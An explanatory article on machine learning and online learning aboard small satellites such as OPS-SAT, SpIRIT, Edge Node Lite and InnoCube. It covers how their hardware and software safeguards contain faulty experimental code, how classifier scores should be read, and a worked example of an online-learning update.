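# Machine learning and online learning on spacecraft under safety constraints and operator control

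## What does it mean for a spacecraft to learn in flight?

Onboard machine learning means running, and in a few cases training, a statistical model on a spacecraft's own computer instead of on the ground. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from examples. Most satellites that carry a network only run it. Engineers train it on Earth, load it before launch or send it up by radio, and then don't change it. In the 2020s, a handful of small satellites changed a network's weights in orbit or used a network's output to turn the craft, while operators on the ground could still stop the experiment. Autonomy in space is older. The planning software Remote Agent flew on the probe Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, and the satellite Earth Observing-1 carried learned classifiers in the 2000s.

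The newer trials took place on CubeSats, satellites built from cubic units ten centimetres on a side. A "3U" CubeSat is three units long, about the size of a loaf of bread.

### The spacecraft and its operators

A spacecraft consists of a bus and a payload. The bus keeps the craft working by supplying power, running the radio and controlling where the craft points. The payload is the equipment the craft carries for its task, such as a camera and its computer. Experimental software normally goes on the payload, because the radio and batteries keep working if the payload computer crashes. OPS-SAT, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 2019 so that outsiders could try their software in orbit, sharply separated its bus from its payload. Gardill, Kinsner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Space Edge Computing and Onboard AI for Real-Time Teleoperations*, call it "effectively two spacecraft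 in the same box", with a bus of standard CubeSat parts monitoring a second, experimental craft that has an 800 MHz processor. A spacecraft or payload flown to try out software in orbit is a flying testbed.

Attitude is the direction in which a spacecraft points. The attitude determination and control system (ADCS) measures it with gyroscopes and other sensors, and changes it mainly with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels inside the craft. When a motor speeds a wheel up in one direction, the craft turns in the other. Magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, also turn the craft, but far more weakly. On InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, the system reads its sensors, computes a command and sends it to the wheels once a second, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues,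 2025). Solar panels, antennas and cameras all work better when this loop keeps the craft pointed in the right direction, and some work only then.

Operators can reach a satellite in low orbit only during a ground pass, the minutes when a ground station can communicate with it. The satellite that hosts Edge Node Lite, a payload from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation, orbits the Earth in about 94 minutes (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, *Learning in Orbit*, 2026). Passes of the InnoCube satellite last about 12 minutes at most. During a pass, the satellite sends down telemetry, the record of its state (voltages, temperatures, wheel speeds), and the operators send up commands, sometimes as a list for the satellite to execute later.

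Operators cannot intervene between ground-station passes, so the craft depends on fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), the onboard functions that detect a fault, contain it and restore operation. The fallback is safe mode, a minimal state in which the craft switches off nonessential systems and waits for commands. On Edge Node Lite's host satellite, safe mode cuts power to the payloads, idles the bus electronics and disables the scheduler.

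### Four things that go by the name of learning

Whether a model's weights change in flight is a separate question from what its output controls, but discussions of "AI in orbit" often conflate the two.

Inference means running a trained model on new data without changing the model, which engineers then call frozen. OPS-SAT's SmartCam worked this way. The satellite could not always aim its camera accurately, and it was sending down too many pictures of black space, blur or glare. A single engineer took less than two weeks to write, test and uplink a network that sorted the pictures with about 95% balanced accuracy (a measure explained below) for each label. Sorting mistakes cause data loss when the software deletes pictures based on the labels. ESA's Φ-Sat-1, launched in September 2020, carried a cloud detector called CloudScout. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) explains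 that CloudScout was meant to drop cloudy images before the downlink. If such a detector mistakes a clear image for a cloudy one, the image never reaches the ground, and operators cannot tell how many clear images they have lost unless they keep a sample of the rejects.

Fine-tuning in orbit means further training an existing model on the spacecraft's own computer, often changing only some of its weights. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes changing only the last layer of a cloud detector on SpIRIT, a University of Melbourne nanosatellite, using ten images labelled with the correct answer, "cloudy" or "clear". If some labels are wrong, or if all the images come from one kind of scene, the new weights may do worse than the old ones on every later image. For an image sorter, the harm is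 still a wrong answer or lost data, and operators can restore the old weights if they kept them on board.

Online learning updates the model after each new observation, without first storing a data set. Labrèche, Evans and colleagues (2022) trained fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) models this way in the OrbitAI experiment on OPS-SAT, described in *OPS-SAT Spacecraft Autonomy with TensorFlow Lite, Unsupervised Learning, and Online Machine Learning*. An ESA report (2022) on a follow-up project describes the task as learning to detect when sunlight reaches the onboard camera. Since nobody inspects the examples before the model learns from them, a failing sensor or a long run of readings from one situation can skew the model between two ground-station passes. The immediate harm is again a wrong answer. If that answer is meant to protect a lens, the error could mean losing the camera,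 but probably not the whole satellite.

A learned model that commands actuators is a different case because a wrong output moves the spacecraft. LeLaR, the network on InnoCube, sent its commands straight to the reaction wheels. Djebko and colleagues considered the possibility that a malfunctioning controller could spin the satellite at more than 20 degrees a second, which would strain its flexible antenna rods, degrade the radio link and make solar power tracking less effective. A spacecraft that can neither charge its batteries nor receive commands is lost. The network in Edge Node Lite had a less direct role. It found the Moon in thermal images, other software turned the Moon's position into a pointing command, and the ADCS calculated how to move the wheels.

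The danger therefore depends more on what the model's output controls than on whether the model learns in flight. The Würzburg team trained LeLaR's network in simulation on the ground, and its weights never changed in flight, yet it could have endangered its satellite. By contrast, SpIRIT's newly trained cloud detector could at worst mislabel pictures. The riskiest combination is a controller that keeps learning while it steers. Airbus developed one for OPS-SAT, called HOPAS. Gardill and colleagues describe it as using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to improve attitude control continuously, but Djebko and colleagues note that its full closed loop ran only in simulation and ground tests.

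### Why anyone wants it

The most common reason is limited radio communication. Izzo, Meoni and colleagues (2022), in *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, point out that a satellite often has only a few minutes of contact a day. Imaging satellites now collect far more data than conventional radio links can carry, the problem that motivates *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference and Generative Data* (2026). SpIRIT, an extreme case, could send about 1 MB a day and receive about 100 KB, shared among its payloads. One full-resolution image took 6 to 7 MB, so sending it would have used the whole downlink for about a week.

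Delay also matters, because news of a wildfire or an eruption loses value while the spacecraft waits for its next pass over a ground station. A deep-space probe may be too far away for anyone on Earth to help it in time.

These are good reasons to run inference on board, but they do not by themselves justify training there, because engineers can also bring some images down, retrain on the ground and send up new weights, as the team of an earlier payload did. Training in orbit makes sense only if conditions there differ from the training data and correcting the model there takes fewer resources than doing so from the ground. SpIRIT's team had a strong case on the first point. They had trained their detector on 76,800 image tiles from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. In orbit, at its default setting, it recognised fewer than one in five of the cloudy images, judged by labels that came mostly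 from weather data. Illumination, viewing geometry and the sensor also keep drifting after launch, so no data set from before launch can match them permanently.

On the second premise, Lupu and colleagues report that for Edge Node Lite, the labels take up 172 KB and the weights 6.5 MB. Over a link as slow as SpIRIT's, the labels would take two days to send and the weights about two months. This difference matters less when only a single layer is updated, because its weights are small too. The obstacle in that case is the images, which would have to be sent down before anyone could train on them.

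### Why operators hesitate

Operators can't go to a satellite to replace a part, and a pass gives them only a few minutes to notice a problem, work out its cause and send a command. InnoCube's team ran LeLaR only live, during passes, until the satellite could execute command lists. Contact can also end permanently. SpIRIT's operators had recovered the updated model's output on only 20 images when spacecraft anomalies ended the campaign early.

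Learning in flight makes software harder to approve, because engineers normally test the exact version that will fly. They can still do this with a frozen network such as LeLaR, whose file of about 105 kB can be tested on the ground and flown unchanged. Fine-tuning in orbit produces untested weights, so the approval has to cover the procedure (which layer may change, on how many examples, for how many steps) and some check on the new weights before anyone relies on them. Online learning never produces a finished version to check, so operators can approve only the rule by which the model changes and the limits on what it may do.

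Hardware also limits learning in flight. Small satellites often run on a few watts, shed heat poorly and carry commercial chips that are not hardened against radiation. In 2022 Izzo and colleagues knew of no mission that had trained a large model in orbit from start to finish. But Lupu and colleagues report that in late 2025 the company Starcloud trained a small language model in orbit on an H100, a data-centre chip. A CubeSat has far too little power for that, and its training runs remain small.

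### How to read the scores

Most of the image and fault-detection results in this field are scores for a classifier that sorts its inputs into two classes. The common scores come from four counts, which a confusion matrix lays out. Take an invented cloud detector and 100 images, of which 80 are cloudy, with "cloudy" as the positive class:

| | Actually cloudy | Actually clear |
|---|---|---|
| Output "cloudy" | 72 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
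| Output "clear" | 8 (false negatives) | 10 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of positive outputs that are correct: 72 of 82, or 0.88. Recall is the share of actual positives that the detector finds, 72 of 80, or 0.90. Specificity is the corresponding share for negatives, and here it is poor: 10 of 20, or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

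which comes to 0.89. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity, 0.70.

A program that outputs "cloudy" every time has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.89, the same as the detector's, although it has no skill. Its balanced accuracy is lower, at 0.50, the value for guessing. The F1 score leaves out true negatives, so it overstates a classifier's skill when positives are common. Positives are common in flight data. Of the 128 images that SpIRIT's team kept for its experiments, 95 were labeled "cloudy".

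A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold finds more clouds but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cloudy image scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means chance, and anything lower means that clear images tend to score higher than cloudy ones. The invented set contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. If it held only three clear images, each would appear in a third of the pairs, and the AUC would not be very informative.

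### The four main trials

Launch, experiment and publication can be years apart. SpIRIT, for example, reached orbit on 1 December 2023 and had operated there for over two years when *CubeSats Reach the Millisecond X-Ray Domain* (2026) described it.

| Craft and trial | Year | What learned | What it could command | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS-SAT, OrbitAI | Launch 2019, results 2022 | Fault-detection models, by online learning in orbit | No actuator reported; it predicted sunlight on the camera | Labrèche and colleagues |
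| SpIRIT | Launch 2023, results 2026 | Last layer of a cloud detector, by fine-tuning in orbit | Nothing; it classified images | Joukhadar and colleagues |
| 6U CubeSat with Edge Node Lite | Experiments 2025–2026 | Network that finds the Moon in thermal images, trained further in orbit | Pointing direction, through the ADCS | Lupu and colleagues |
| InnoCube, LeLaR | Launch and first test 2025 | Attitude controller, trained on the ground and frozen in flight | Torque of the three reaction wheels | Djebko and colleagues |

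## How is a test satellite built so that faulty software cannot destroy it?

ESA flew OPS-SAT to run programs that outsiders had written, and the Edge Node Lite team planned to upload some of its experiments after launch. Nobody could test all of that software as thoroughly as the software that keeps a satellite operating, so both designs depend on recoverability. A spacecraft can recover from a software fault if, whatever the faulty program does, the spacecraft keeps its batteries charged and its temperatures within limits, and can still receive and carry out a command to switch off the affected computer. If the program crashes, hangs or produces nonsense, the operators lose an experiment and some time, but can try again.

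Most missions avoid this risk by refusing untried software. *Innovating ground software systems* (Marszk, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting deadlock, in which a technology cannot fly because it has never flown. According to ESA's *Outstanding International Achievements for the OPS-SAT Mission Control Team*, OPS-SAT's planners wanted a craft that looked like an advanced ESA spacecraft from the ground but could survive errors that normally end a mission.

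### OPS-SAT's design rules

eoPortal's *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)* reproduces a list of requirements that an early design study set for the mission. The satellite had to be safe by design even when its processor was not running. The designers could not assume that any unit would always work, and every unit had to be recoverable from the ground.

To be safe without the processor, a satellite must not depend for its survival on any program that an experimenter supplies or can replace. OPS-SAT has solar panels on most of its faces and a passive thermal design, so it should stay powered and within its temperature limits even while tumbling. Many satellites turn towards the Sun in safe mode, which requires working sensors, actuators and control software. OPS-SAT's safe mode instead switches off the fine-pointing system and accepts whatever attitude results, so less software has to work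 when something goes wrong.

The rule is very important for learned controllers, because experimenters could command the reaction wheels from the experimental processor, and a bad controller could set the satellite spinning. The designers made the satellite able to survive tumbling rather than put a filter between the processor and the wheels, because any filter strict enough to block every dangerous command would probably have blocked some interesting experiments too.

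The designers could not count on any unit being dependable, so they needed spares and switches. The plans gave each subsystem its own switchable power line, at least 20 in all, so that the onboard computer could cut and restore power to one board while the others kept running. These power lines also protect against latch-up, a short circuit that radiation can trigger in a chip and that lasts until the power goes off. *The redundancy and fail-safe concept of the OPS-SAT payload processing platform* (Zeif, Henkel and colleagues, 2018) describes at least two identical mainboards for the experimental processor. In the simpler arrangement, called cold redundancy, one board runs and the others stay off until it suffers a critical hardware failure. In the alternative, a second board monitors the first and takes over when it detects a failure. Switches on the data lines can also disconnect a board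 from the rest of the payload, which protects the other units if a broken board floods their shared connection with meaningless data.

The requirements included at least two communication routes, independent in both hardware and software, and contact in any orientation, so that operators could recover the satellite from the ground. The main route is an S-band radio with an antenna on each side of the satellite. It receives 256 kilobits a second, or at most about 19 megabytes in a ten-minute pass. The backup is a UHF radio that carries 9.6 kilobits a second, or about 0.7 megabytes in the same pass. That is too slow for uploading large experiments but more than enough for a command to cut power. Labrèche and Mladenov explain in *Open-Source Software in Space Operations* that the UHF link also needs less exact pointing, so it is the preferred channel when a fault has left the satellite in an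 unusual orientation. The backup is especially important because OPS-SAT let experimenters try their own protocols on the S-band link, and an experiment could disable that link without affecting the UHF radio.

### Where the bus ends and the experiment begins

These rules led to the split between bus and payload. As flown, the bus consisted of commercial CubeSat units: an onboard computer, the UHF radio, the power system with its batteries and solar panels, and a satellite-navigation receiver. The payload held the experimental processor, the camera, the fast radios, a software-defined radio, and the fine attitude control system with its reaction wheels and star tracker. The experimental processor ran Linux on a dual-core chip with 1 GB of memory, next to a block of reprogrammable logic. A separate FDIR computer monitored the payload units and controlled their power and data lines.

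Experimenters could therefore replace software, crash the operating system or reprogram the logic on their side of the boundary without stopping the bus. According to eoPortal, ESA also designed the satellite to switch itself off at the first sign of trouble, so that a risky experiment would fail early and its team could try again.

In practice, the bus and payload were less separate than designed. During commissioning, the team found that the bus's coarse attitude control did not point the satellite properly at the Sun or the Earth, so they rushed the payload's finer system into service to replace it. Good pointing helps charge the batteries and improves the fast radio link. Once routine operations rely on a payload unit for pointing, the satellite can still survive with the payload switched off, but it works less well.

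### An experimenter's app, from upload to removal

Experiments ran on OPS-SAT much like apps on a phone. A team began on the ground with a template package, documentation and remote sessions on a test board. ESA's operations centre also had a "flatsat", a set of the satellite's electronics laid out on a bench, and a larger engineering model. According to eoPortal, the original concept was to let experimenters load complete software images every day without extensive checking by ESA, if each image passed a basic safety test on the flatsat.

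Marszk and colleagues report that ESA required every experiment's compiled program to be validated before it ran in orbit, and that ESA's own servers assembled the package and kept an auditable record. Experimenters delivered their files to a relay server separate from the operational network. The team divided the whole system, from the ground networks to the satellite, into five security domains and assessed the risk to each. The experimental processor and the spacecraft bus were separate domains, so permission to run code on the processor did not include permission to command the bus.

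The flight control team then uploaded the package with a file-transfer protocol that requests missing pieces again, so an interrupted upload could resume. On the satellite, the app ran without administrator rights. It accessed the camera, the attitude system and other devices through the NanoSat MO Framework, a software layer between apps and the hardware. According to the encyclopedia article *OPS SAT*, operators could install, start and stop these apps in space and monitor and control them from the ground. If an app worked properly, operators could end an experiment by stopping the app and deleting its files. If the app had crashed the operating system, the bus could switch the experimental processor off and on again. If the board itself had failed, the operators had a spare.

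The checks on the ground made a bad upload less likely, and the power switch limited the harm one could do. The power switch matters more for software that keeps learning after those checks.

OPS-SAT's record supports the design, since no experiment destroyed the satellite. Marszk and colleagues count 285 experiments by 134 teams before it re-entered the atmosphere on 22 May 2024, almost four and a half years after launch. They report that teams could collect results as little as one day after programming an experiment. ESA attributes the satellite's early descent to stronger solar activity, which increased drag. The count would be better evidence if it included how many experiments hung the processor or forced a reset, because a well-behaved program does not test the recovery system.

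### Edge Node Lite's safeguards, from the inside out

Edge Node Lite shares its satellite with a conventional bus, but its designers spread protection over more layers. The learning runs on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 NX, a commercial module with a graphics processor, which has a one-terabyte solid-state drive. A much simpler computer, a radiation-tolerant microcontroller, supervises the Jetson and connects it to the bus, which has its own Flight Computer. Each safeguard that Lupu and colleagues list protects one of these three computers.

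The innermost layer is the container. Docker, the container software on the Jetson, packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the system, so a faulty program can delete or overwrite only the files its container exposes. To update an experiment, the team uploads its source code and the Jetson builds a new container image on board. A container is a weaker barrier than a second computer because all containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, and a program can still use up processor time or memory unless someone has set limits.

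The team reserved two processor cores for the service that executes commands from the bus, so it gets processor time however busy an experiment keeps the other cores. An operator can use the service to inspect the system or stop a container.

The microcontroller is outside the Jetson and controls its power. If the Jetson no longer starts, the microcontroller can still report basic telemetry, so the operators can tell a dead payload from one whose operating system has failed. The microcontroller also relays attitude commands from the Jetson to the satellite's attitude control board, which becomes important when the Jetson sends wrong commands.

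The Flight Computer in turn controls power to the whole payload and typically leaves it on for less than an hour, which is less than one orbit. The team chose a 15-watt mode for the Jetson, so an hour's run uses at most about 15 watt-hours, whatever the software does. After a year in orbit, the drive had logged about 45 hours of operation, roughly half a percent of the time. Experimental programs could not run the rest of the time because their computer was off.

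Cutting a computer's power while it is writing a file can leave its storage unreadable. *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* reports that during ground testing of CuPID, another CubeSat, slow voltage drops during writes corrupted the data partition twice.

 

The same 2023 paper reports that the fix was to detach the partition in software before every planned shutdown. This does not help when the power fails without warning, which is common in orbit. OPS-SAT evidently had storage trouble too, since ESA's *OPS-SAT-1 Publications* lists a 2023 paper on recovering the experimental processor from file-system corruption.

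Edge Node Lite uses the file system OpenZFS to protect its files from power cuts and data corruption. OpenZFS writes each new version of the data to a free part of the drive and switches to it only when the write is complete, so a power cut leaves the old version intact. It also stores a checksum with each block of data, which reveals later corruption. The team had it keep two copies of critical operating-system files, so that it could repair one from the other, but only one copy of sensor data, to save space. The team checked every file after six months in orbit and again after twelve, and found no checksum errors.

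ZFS can also keep a snapshot, a record of the whole file system at one moment. The team stored one from the time of launch, and the microcontroller can trigger a return to it through an electrical signal on a dedicated pin, even if the Jetson can't accept a typed command. Operators would then presumably lose whatever the Jetson had stored since launch, including weights trained in orbit, unless they had already sent copies to the ground.

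The remaining layers protect the bus. The Flight Computer has a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the computer unless software restarts the countdown in time. On this satellite the countdown is ten seconds, and only the idle task, which has the lowest priority, may restart it. If a higher-priority task gets stuck in a loop and takes all the processor time, the idle task never runs and the timer expires. The watchdog does not catch every hang. If two tasks wait for each other forever, they use no processor time, so the idle task would keep restarting the countdown.

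After a power reset, the Flight Computer starts from a "golden image", a read-only copy of its basic software. Operators can upload a second, patchable image for updates, and if it fails, the computer returns to the golden image at the next start. No upload can damage the golden image, but the team had to get it right before launch because nobody can correct a mistake in it during flight.

The Flight Computer can enter safe mode when battery voltage, battery temperature or avionics temperature crosses a set threshold, so nobody has to identify a software fault first. The response is the same whether a runaway program, a broken heater or a badly pointed solar panel drains the battery. Operators can also power-cycle almost all the avionics. The antennas work in nearly any attitude, and sending data down requires no particular pointing, so a satellite that has lost its orientation can still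 communicate with operators.

Ground testing revealed a fault that these layers would have handled poorly. When the team first ran the training program on an engineering model, the Jetson lost power after about 30 seconds. Earlier power tests had run an endless matrix multiplication, which drew more power on average than training does. But training produced very short current spikes that the satellite's power system could not supply, so the voltage fell below the 12 volts the Jetson needs. Lowering the Jetson's power mode from 20 to 15 watts solved the problem. In orbit, the safeguards might well have protected the satellite, but every attempt at training would have failed in the same way.

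### A faulty upload, layer by layer

Suppose the team uploads a new image-processing program with a bug that makes it start copies of itself endlessly. The Jetson builds and runs the container, and within seconds the copies occupy every core available to them. The container blocks the program's access to most of the file system but does not limit its processor use. The command service still runs on its two reserved cores. If the satellite is in contact with the ground, an operator notices the load and stops the container.

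If the copies also fill the memory, the command service may freeze with everything else on the Jetson, because reserving cores does not reserve memory. The microcontroller is a separate machine and keeps working. During a pass, operators can see from its telemetry that the Jetson has stopped responding and command the microcontroller to cut the Jetson's power. Between passes, operators cannot send that command, so the Jetson stays hung until the Flight Computer switches the payload off at the end of its allotted power-on time, usually within the hour.

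The ten-second watchdog and the golden image are not involved in this because they belong to the Flight Computer, which has been running normally throughout and does not need to reset.

ZFS should have preserved the Jetson's files through the abrupt shutdown. If the Jetson starts normally at the next power-up, the operators can delete the faulty container before it runs again. If the upload has damaged the operating system and the Jetson fails to start, the microcontroller can restore the launch snapshot.

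The watchdog does matter if the faulty upload is an update to the Flight Computer itself. If a high-priority task in the new image enters an endless loop, the idle task stops running and the watchdog resets the computer within about ten seconds. The satellite then returns to the golden image. The operators lose the update, but they can communicate with the satellite as before at the next pass.

Edge Node Lite has had at least one mild software failure in orbit. The code crashed during the first attempt to track the Moon, on 25 November 2025, and the team tried again on 10 December. A crash is easier to deal with than a hang because the program stops by itself. Lupu and colleagues do not report ever needing the snapshot or the golden image to rescue the satellite, so confidence in those layers comes more from design and ground testing than from experience in flight.

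### Faults that get past the layers

All of these protections depend on a working bus. OPS-SAT nearly failed before any experimenter had used it. Marszk and colleagues report that the ground received no UHF packets on the first passes, and that full two-way communication took about two months to establish. The causes included wrong settings on board and radio noise at the ground stations, and fixing the link required a new radio configuration and a stronger uplink from Graz. *Operational Challenges and Achievements of the OPS-SAT-1 Mission* (Evans, 2025) also lists reaction wheel failures, which reloading software cannot repair, and anomalies in the control algorithms among the mission's main problems. On SpIRIT, too, problems with the spacecraft cut the learning experiment short.

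Edge Node Lite's host has a similar limit. The main power reset excludes the Flight Computer and core parts of the power system, which must stay on for the reset to work. If one of them fails permanently, no layer outside it can take over. Radiation can cause such failures, and restoring a software snapshot cannot repair a damaged chip.

A harmful command can also get through if it looks valid. Watchdogs detect a computer that has stopped doing its work, and containers restrict which files a program can reach, but neither can detect that a command to turn left should have been a command to turn right. The microcontroller passes on the attitude commands that the Jetson sends, and the safeguards that Lupu and colleagues list include no check on whether those commands are sensible. In the early Moon-tracking runs, someone had inadvertently set the control gain to 2, which made every correction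 twice as large as it should have been and contributed to the satellite's swinging back and forth past its target. This did not trigger any of the safeguards, because every program was running and every command was well formed.

The satellite's physical design limited the damage faulty software could do. It has no thrusters, so a wrong command could not change its orbit, and its antennas worked almost as well in the wrong attitude. If poor pointing had drained the battery, the safe-mode threshold would have stopped the experiment only once the charge was low. InnoCube's Safety Cage acts earlier by switching off a controller that breaks fixed limits on the satellite's motion.

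Deliberate attacks exploit the same gap, since an attacker's commands can be as well formed as an operator's. In 2023 Thales took part in a hacking demonstration on OPS-SAT in orbit, and ESA's publication list includes a talk about it subtitled "trading an experiment for a whole OPS-SAT". The separation between processor and bus was supposed to close that route from an experiment to control of the whole satellite. A satellite that accepts code from outsiders has to withstand attacks as well as mistakes, and a design that recovers reliably from accidental faults may do less well against someone who knows how the recovery works.

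## Can a satellite learn from its own sensors, one reading at a time?

In the OrbitAI experiment, the OPS-SAT satellite trained classifiers on its sensor readings as they came in, to detect when sunlight threatened the camera lens. According to Labrèche's public code repository, *OPS-SAT OrbitAI*, the experiment aimed to move training from the ground into flight, and one model reached 89% balanced accuracy and an F1 score of 95%.

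### What OrbitAI trained

A classifier can only learn from labelled readings, and nobody was in orbit to label them. In a later repetition of the experiment on the ground, described in *On-Board Software as a Service for Machine Learning*, Guzman, Labrèche and colleagues (2022) used a short program to do the labelling. It compared one sensor value with 1.0472 and assigned a label of 1 if the value was lower and 0 otherwise. Since 1.0472 is π/3, or 60 degrees in radians, the value was almost certainly an angle, and a label of 1 probably meant that the Sun was within 60 degrees of the camera's line of sight.

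OPS-SAT had two kinds of sensor that could supply such an angle. *On-Orbit ADCS Sensor Evaluation on ESA's OPS-SAT Mission* (Kubicka, 2021) describes a fine sun sensor and six photodiodes, one on each side of the craft. Each photodiode's current depends on how directly the Sun shines on it.

The repository contains two kinds of learning code, both in C++. One is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The other is a set of online algorithms in a folder named "Mochi", which suggests that they came from the open-source library *MochiMochi*. Of that library's six methods, Adam and Adagrad-RDA follow the slope of the error and adapt the step size for each weight. The passive-aggressive method changes the weights just enough to correct the latest mistake. AROW, SCW and NHERD also track the uncertainty in each weight.

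Labrèche's summary omits which algorithm scored 89% and 95%, how the others performed, and how many readings the test used. But the repository includes flight logs, logged training data and saved models from the first runs, so other researchers can recompute the scores.

The models made predictions but did not operate the camera. Labrèche writes that they "can be used to protect" the lens, and Guzman and colleagues describe the goal as detecting events that require protection, but neither reports that a model's output ever triggered a command. OrbitAI tested detection, the first of the three functions in fault detection, isolation and recovery. Protecting the lens would have needed a second program to turn the satellite away or cancel a photograph.

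### One update by hand

AROW, short for adaptive regularization of weight vectors, is a good example of how these methods work, and a plausible candidate for the flight. The version below handles an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, such as scaled readings from two light sensors. The model has a weight for each input, w₁ and w₂, and computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A positive score s means "exposed" and a negative one means "safe". The label y is +1 for exposed and −1 for safe, so the product y × s is positive when the model is right. If y × s is at least 1, the model was right by a comfortable margin and the algorithm leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the algorithm corrects it.

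Each weight also has a variance, σ₁ or σ₂, which is large while the algorithm has little evidence about that weight. A fixed setting r controls how cautious the updates are. The algorithm first computes

β = 1 / (σ₁x₁² + σ₂x₂² + r) and α = β × (1 − y × s),

and then changes each weight and each variance:

wᵢ becomes wᵢ + α × y × σᵢ × xᵢ

σᵢ becomes σᵢ − β × σᵢ² × xᵢ²

Suppose both weights start at 0, both variances start at 1, and r is 5. The first reading is (2, 1) and its label is "exposed", so y = +1. The score is 0, which predicts neither label. β = 1 / (4 + 1 + 5) = 0.1, and α is also 0.1. The weights become 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The variances fall to 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. If the same reading came again, its score would be 0.5, which has the same sign as the correct label.

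A second reading, (1, 2), comes with the label "safe". The model scores it at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is wrong, and the same formulas apply:

| Reading | Label | Score before | Weights after | Variances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | exposed | 0 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.90 |
| (1, 2) | safe | 0.40 | 0.11, −0.17 | 0.56, 0.55 |

The second weight moved three times as far as the first because its input was twice as large and its variance was one and a half times as large. The variance was larger because the model had learned less about that weight from the first reading. The model now gets both readings right, though it barely gets the first one right, with a score of 0.04.

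### Why this suits a small computer, and what it costs

After each update, the program can discard the reading because everything it has learned is stored in the weights and variances, a total of twelve numbers for six photodiodes. Every update uses the same amount of memory and takes the same few dozen additions and multiplications, so an engineer can calculate before launch how much memory and time the program will need. If the power fails, the satellite loses only what it has learned since it last saved those numbers.

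This memory saving was convenient on OPS-SAT but hardly necessary. The ground repetition used 1,190 records, each with six four-byte values. Together they would fill about 29 kilobytes, a tiny part of the experimental processor's memory. The saving matters more on a microcontroller with only a few kilobytes free, or when data collection continues indefinitely. Storing one record a second would take about 750 megabytes a year.

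A program that discards its readings can't go back and correct a label that later turns out to be wrong, and it has no stored set on which to compare a new model with an older one. The usual test is to have the program predict the label for each reading before receiving it, and to count the errors as it goes. This can still overstate the model's accuracy, because two readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may cover only a few separate encounters with the Sun.

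### How 89% and 95% fit together

The two published scores look inconsistent until one asks how common the positive class was. Take 1,000 invented readings, 800 of them positive, and a model with a recall of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.85:

| | Actually exposed | Actually safe |
|---|---|---|
| Output "exposed" | 744 | 30 |
| Output "safe" | 56 | 170 |

The balanced accuracy is 0.89, the precision is 0.96 (744 of 774), and the F1 score is about 0.95. If there were 200 positives and 800 negatives instead, the same model would raise 186 correct alarms and 120 false ones. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.89, but its F1 score would drop to 0.74.

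The two published scores also imply that roughly two-thirds or more of OrbitAI's test readings were positive. A balanced accuracy of 0.89 means that recall and specificity add up to 1.78, so even a model with perfect recall would misclassify 22% of the negatives. An F1 score of 0.95 allows only about one error per ten true positives. Both scores are possible only if there were fewer than half as many negatives as positives, and a lower recall tightens that limit. Always answering "positive" would have given an F1 score of at least 0.8 on such data, so the balanced accuracy is the more informative figure.

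That majority is odd if "positive" meant that the Sun was within 60 degrees of the camera's axis. Such a cone covers a quarter of the sky, so a satellite tumbling at random would be exposed at most a quarter of the time. Either the test data came from periods when the satellite kept its camera side towards the Sun, or "positive" meant something else, perhaps "safe". In the first case, the score might not hold when the satellite is oriented differently.

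Neither score accounts for a missed exposure being worse than a false alarm. In the invented table, the model misses 56 exposures and raises 30 false alarms. A false alarm means losing a photograph, whereas a missed exposure could in the worst case destroy the camera. A team using the model to protect the camera would shift its threshold to catch more exposures and accept a lower score.

### Would a simple rule have done the job?

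If danger means a sensor reading below 1.0472, one line of code that compares the reading with 1.0472 will detect it perfectly. A model that receives the same reading as an input can at best learn the same rule. This may have happened in the ground repetition, where Guzman and colleagues trained eight classifiers and found that the predictions on new data points matched the expected labels. The lower score in flight suggests that the flight model had a harder task, perhaps because the readings were noisier or the inputs did not include the sensor used for labelling.

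Learning would be more useful in that last case, because a model that infers the camera-side reading from the other sensors could take over if the camera-side sensor failed. But geometry can already do most of this without learning. The brightness of a sunlit face depends on the cosine of the Sun's angle to it, so three faces at right angles to one another determine the Sun's direction, and Kubicka combined the photodiodes in threes to use this. A model restricted to the five remaining photodiodes could also mistake the most dangerous position for darkness. When the Sun shines straight into the camera, the four side faces get only grazing light and the back face gets none, so these photodiodes read much the same as they do at night. The model would need another input, such as the current from the solar panels.

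OrbitAI's team gave reasons for training on board, which is a separate matter from whether this task needed learning. Labrèche argues that earlier missions had only run models trained on the ground. ESA's executive summary of the follow-up project (2022) adds that each retraining on the ground requires downloading new data. Sensor readings, unlike images, download quickly. At the size assumed above, all 1,190 records would take about 24 seconds even over OPS-SAT's slow backup radio. The remaining reason to train on board is to avoid the delay between ground passes, which could be much longer for a distant probe.

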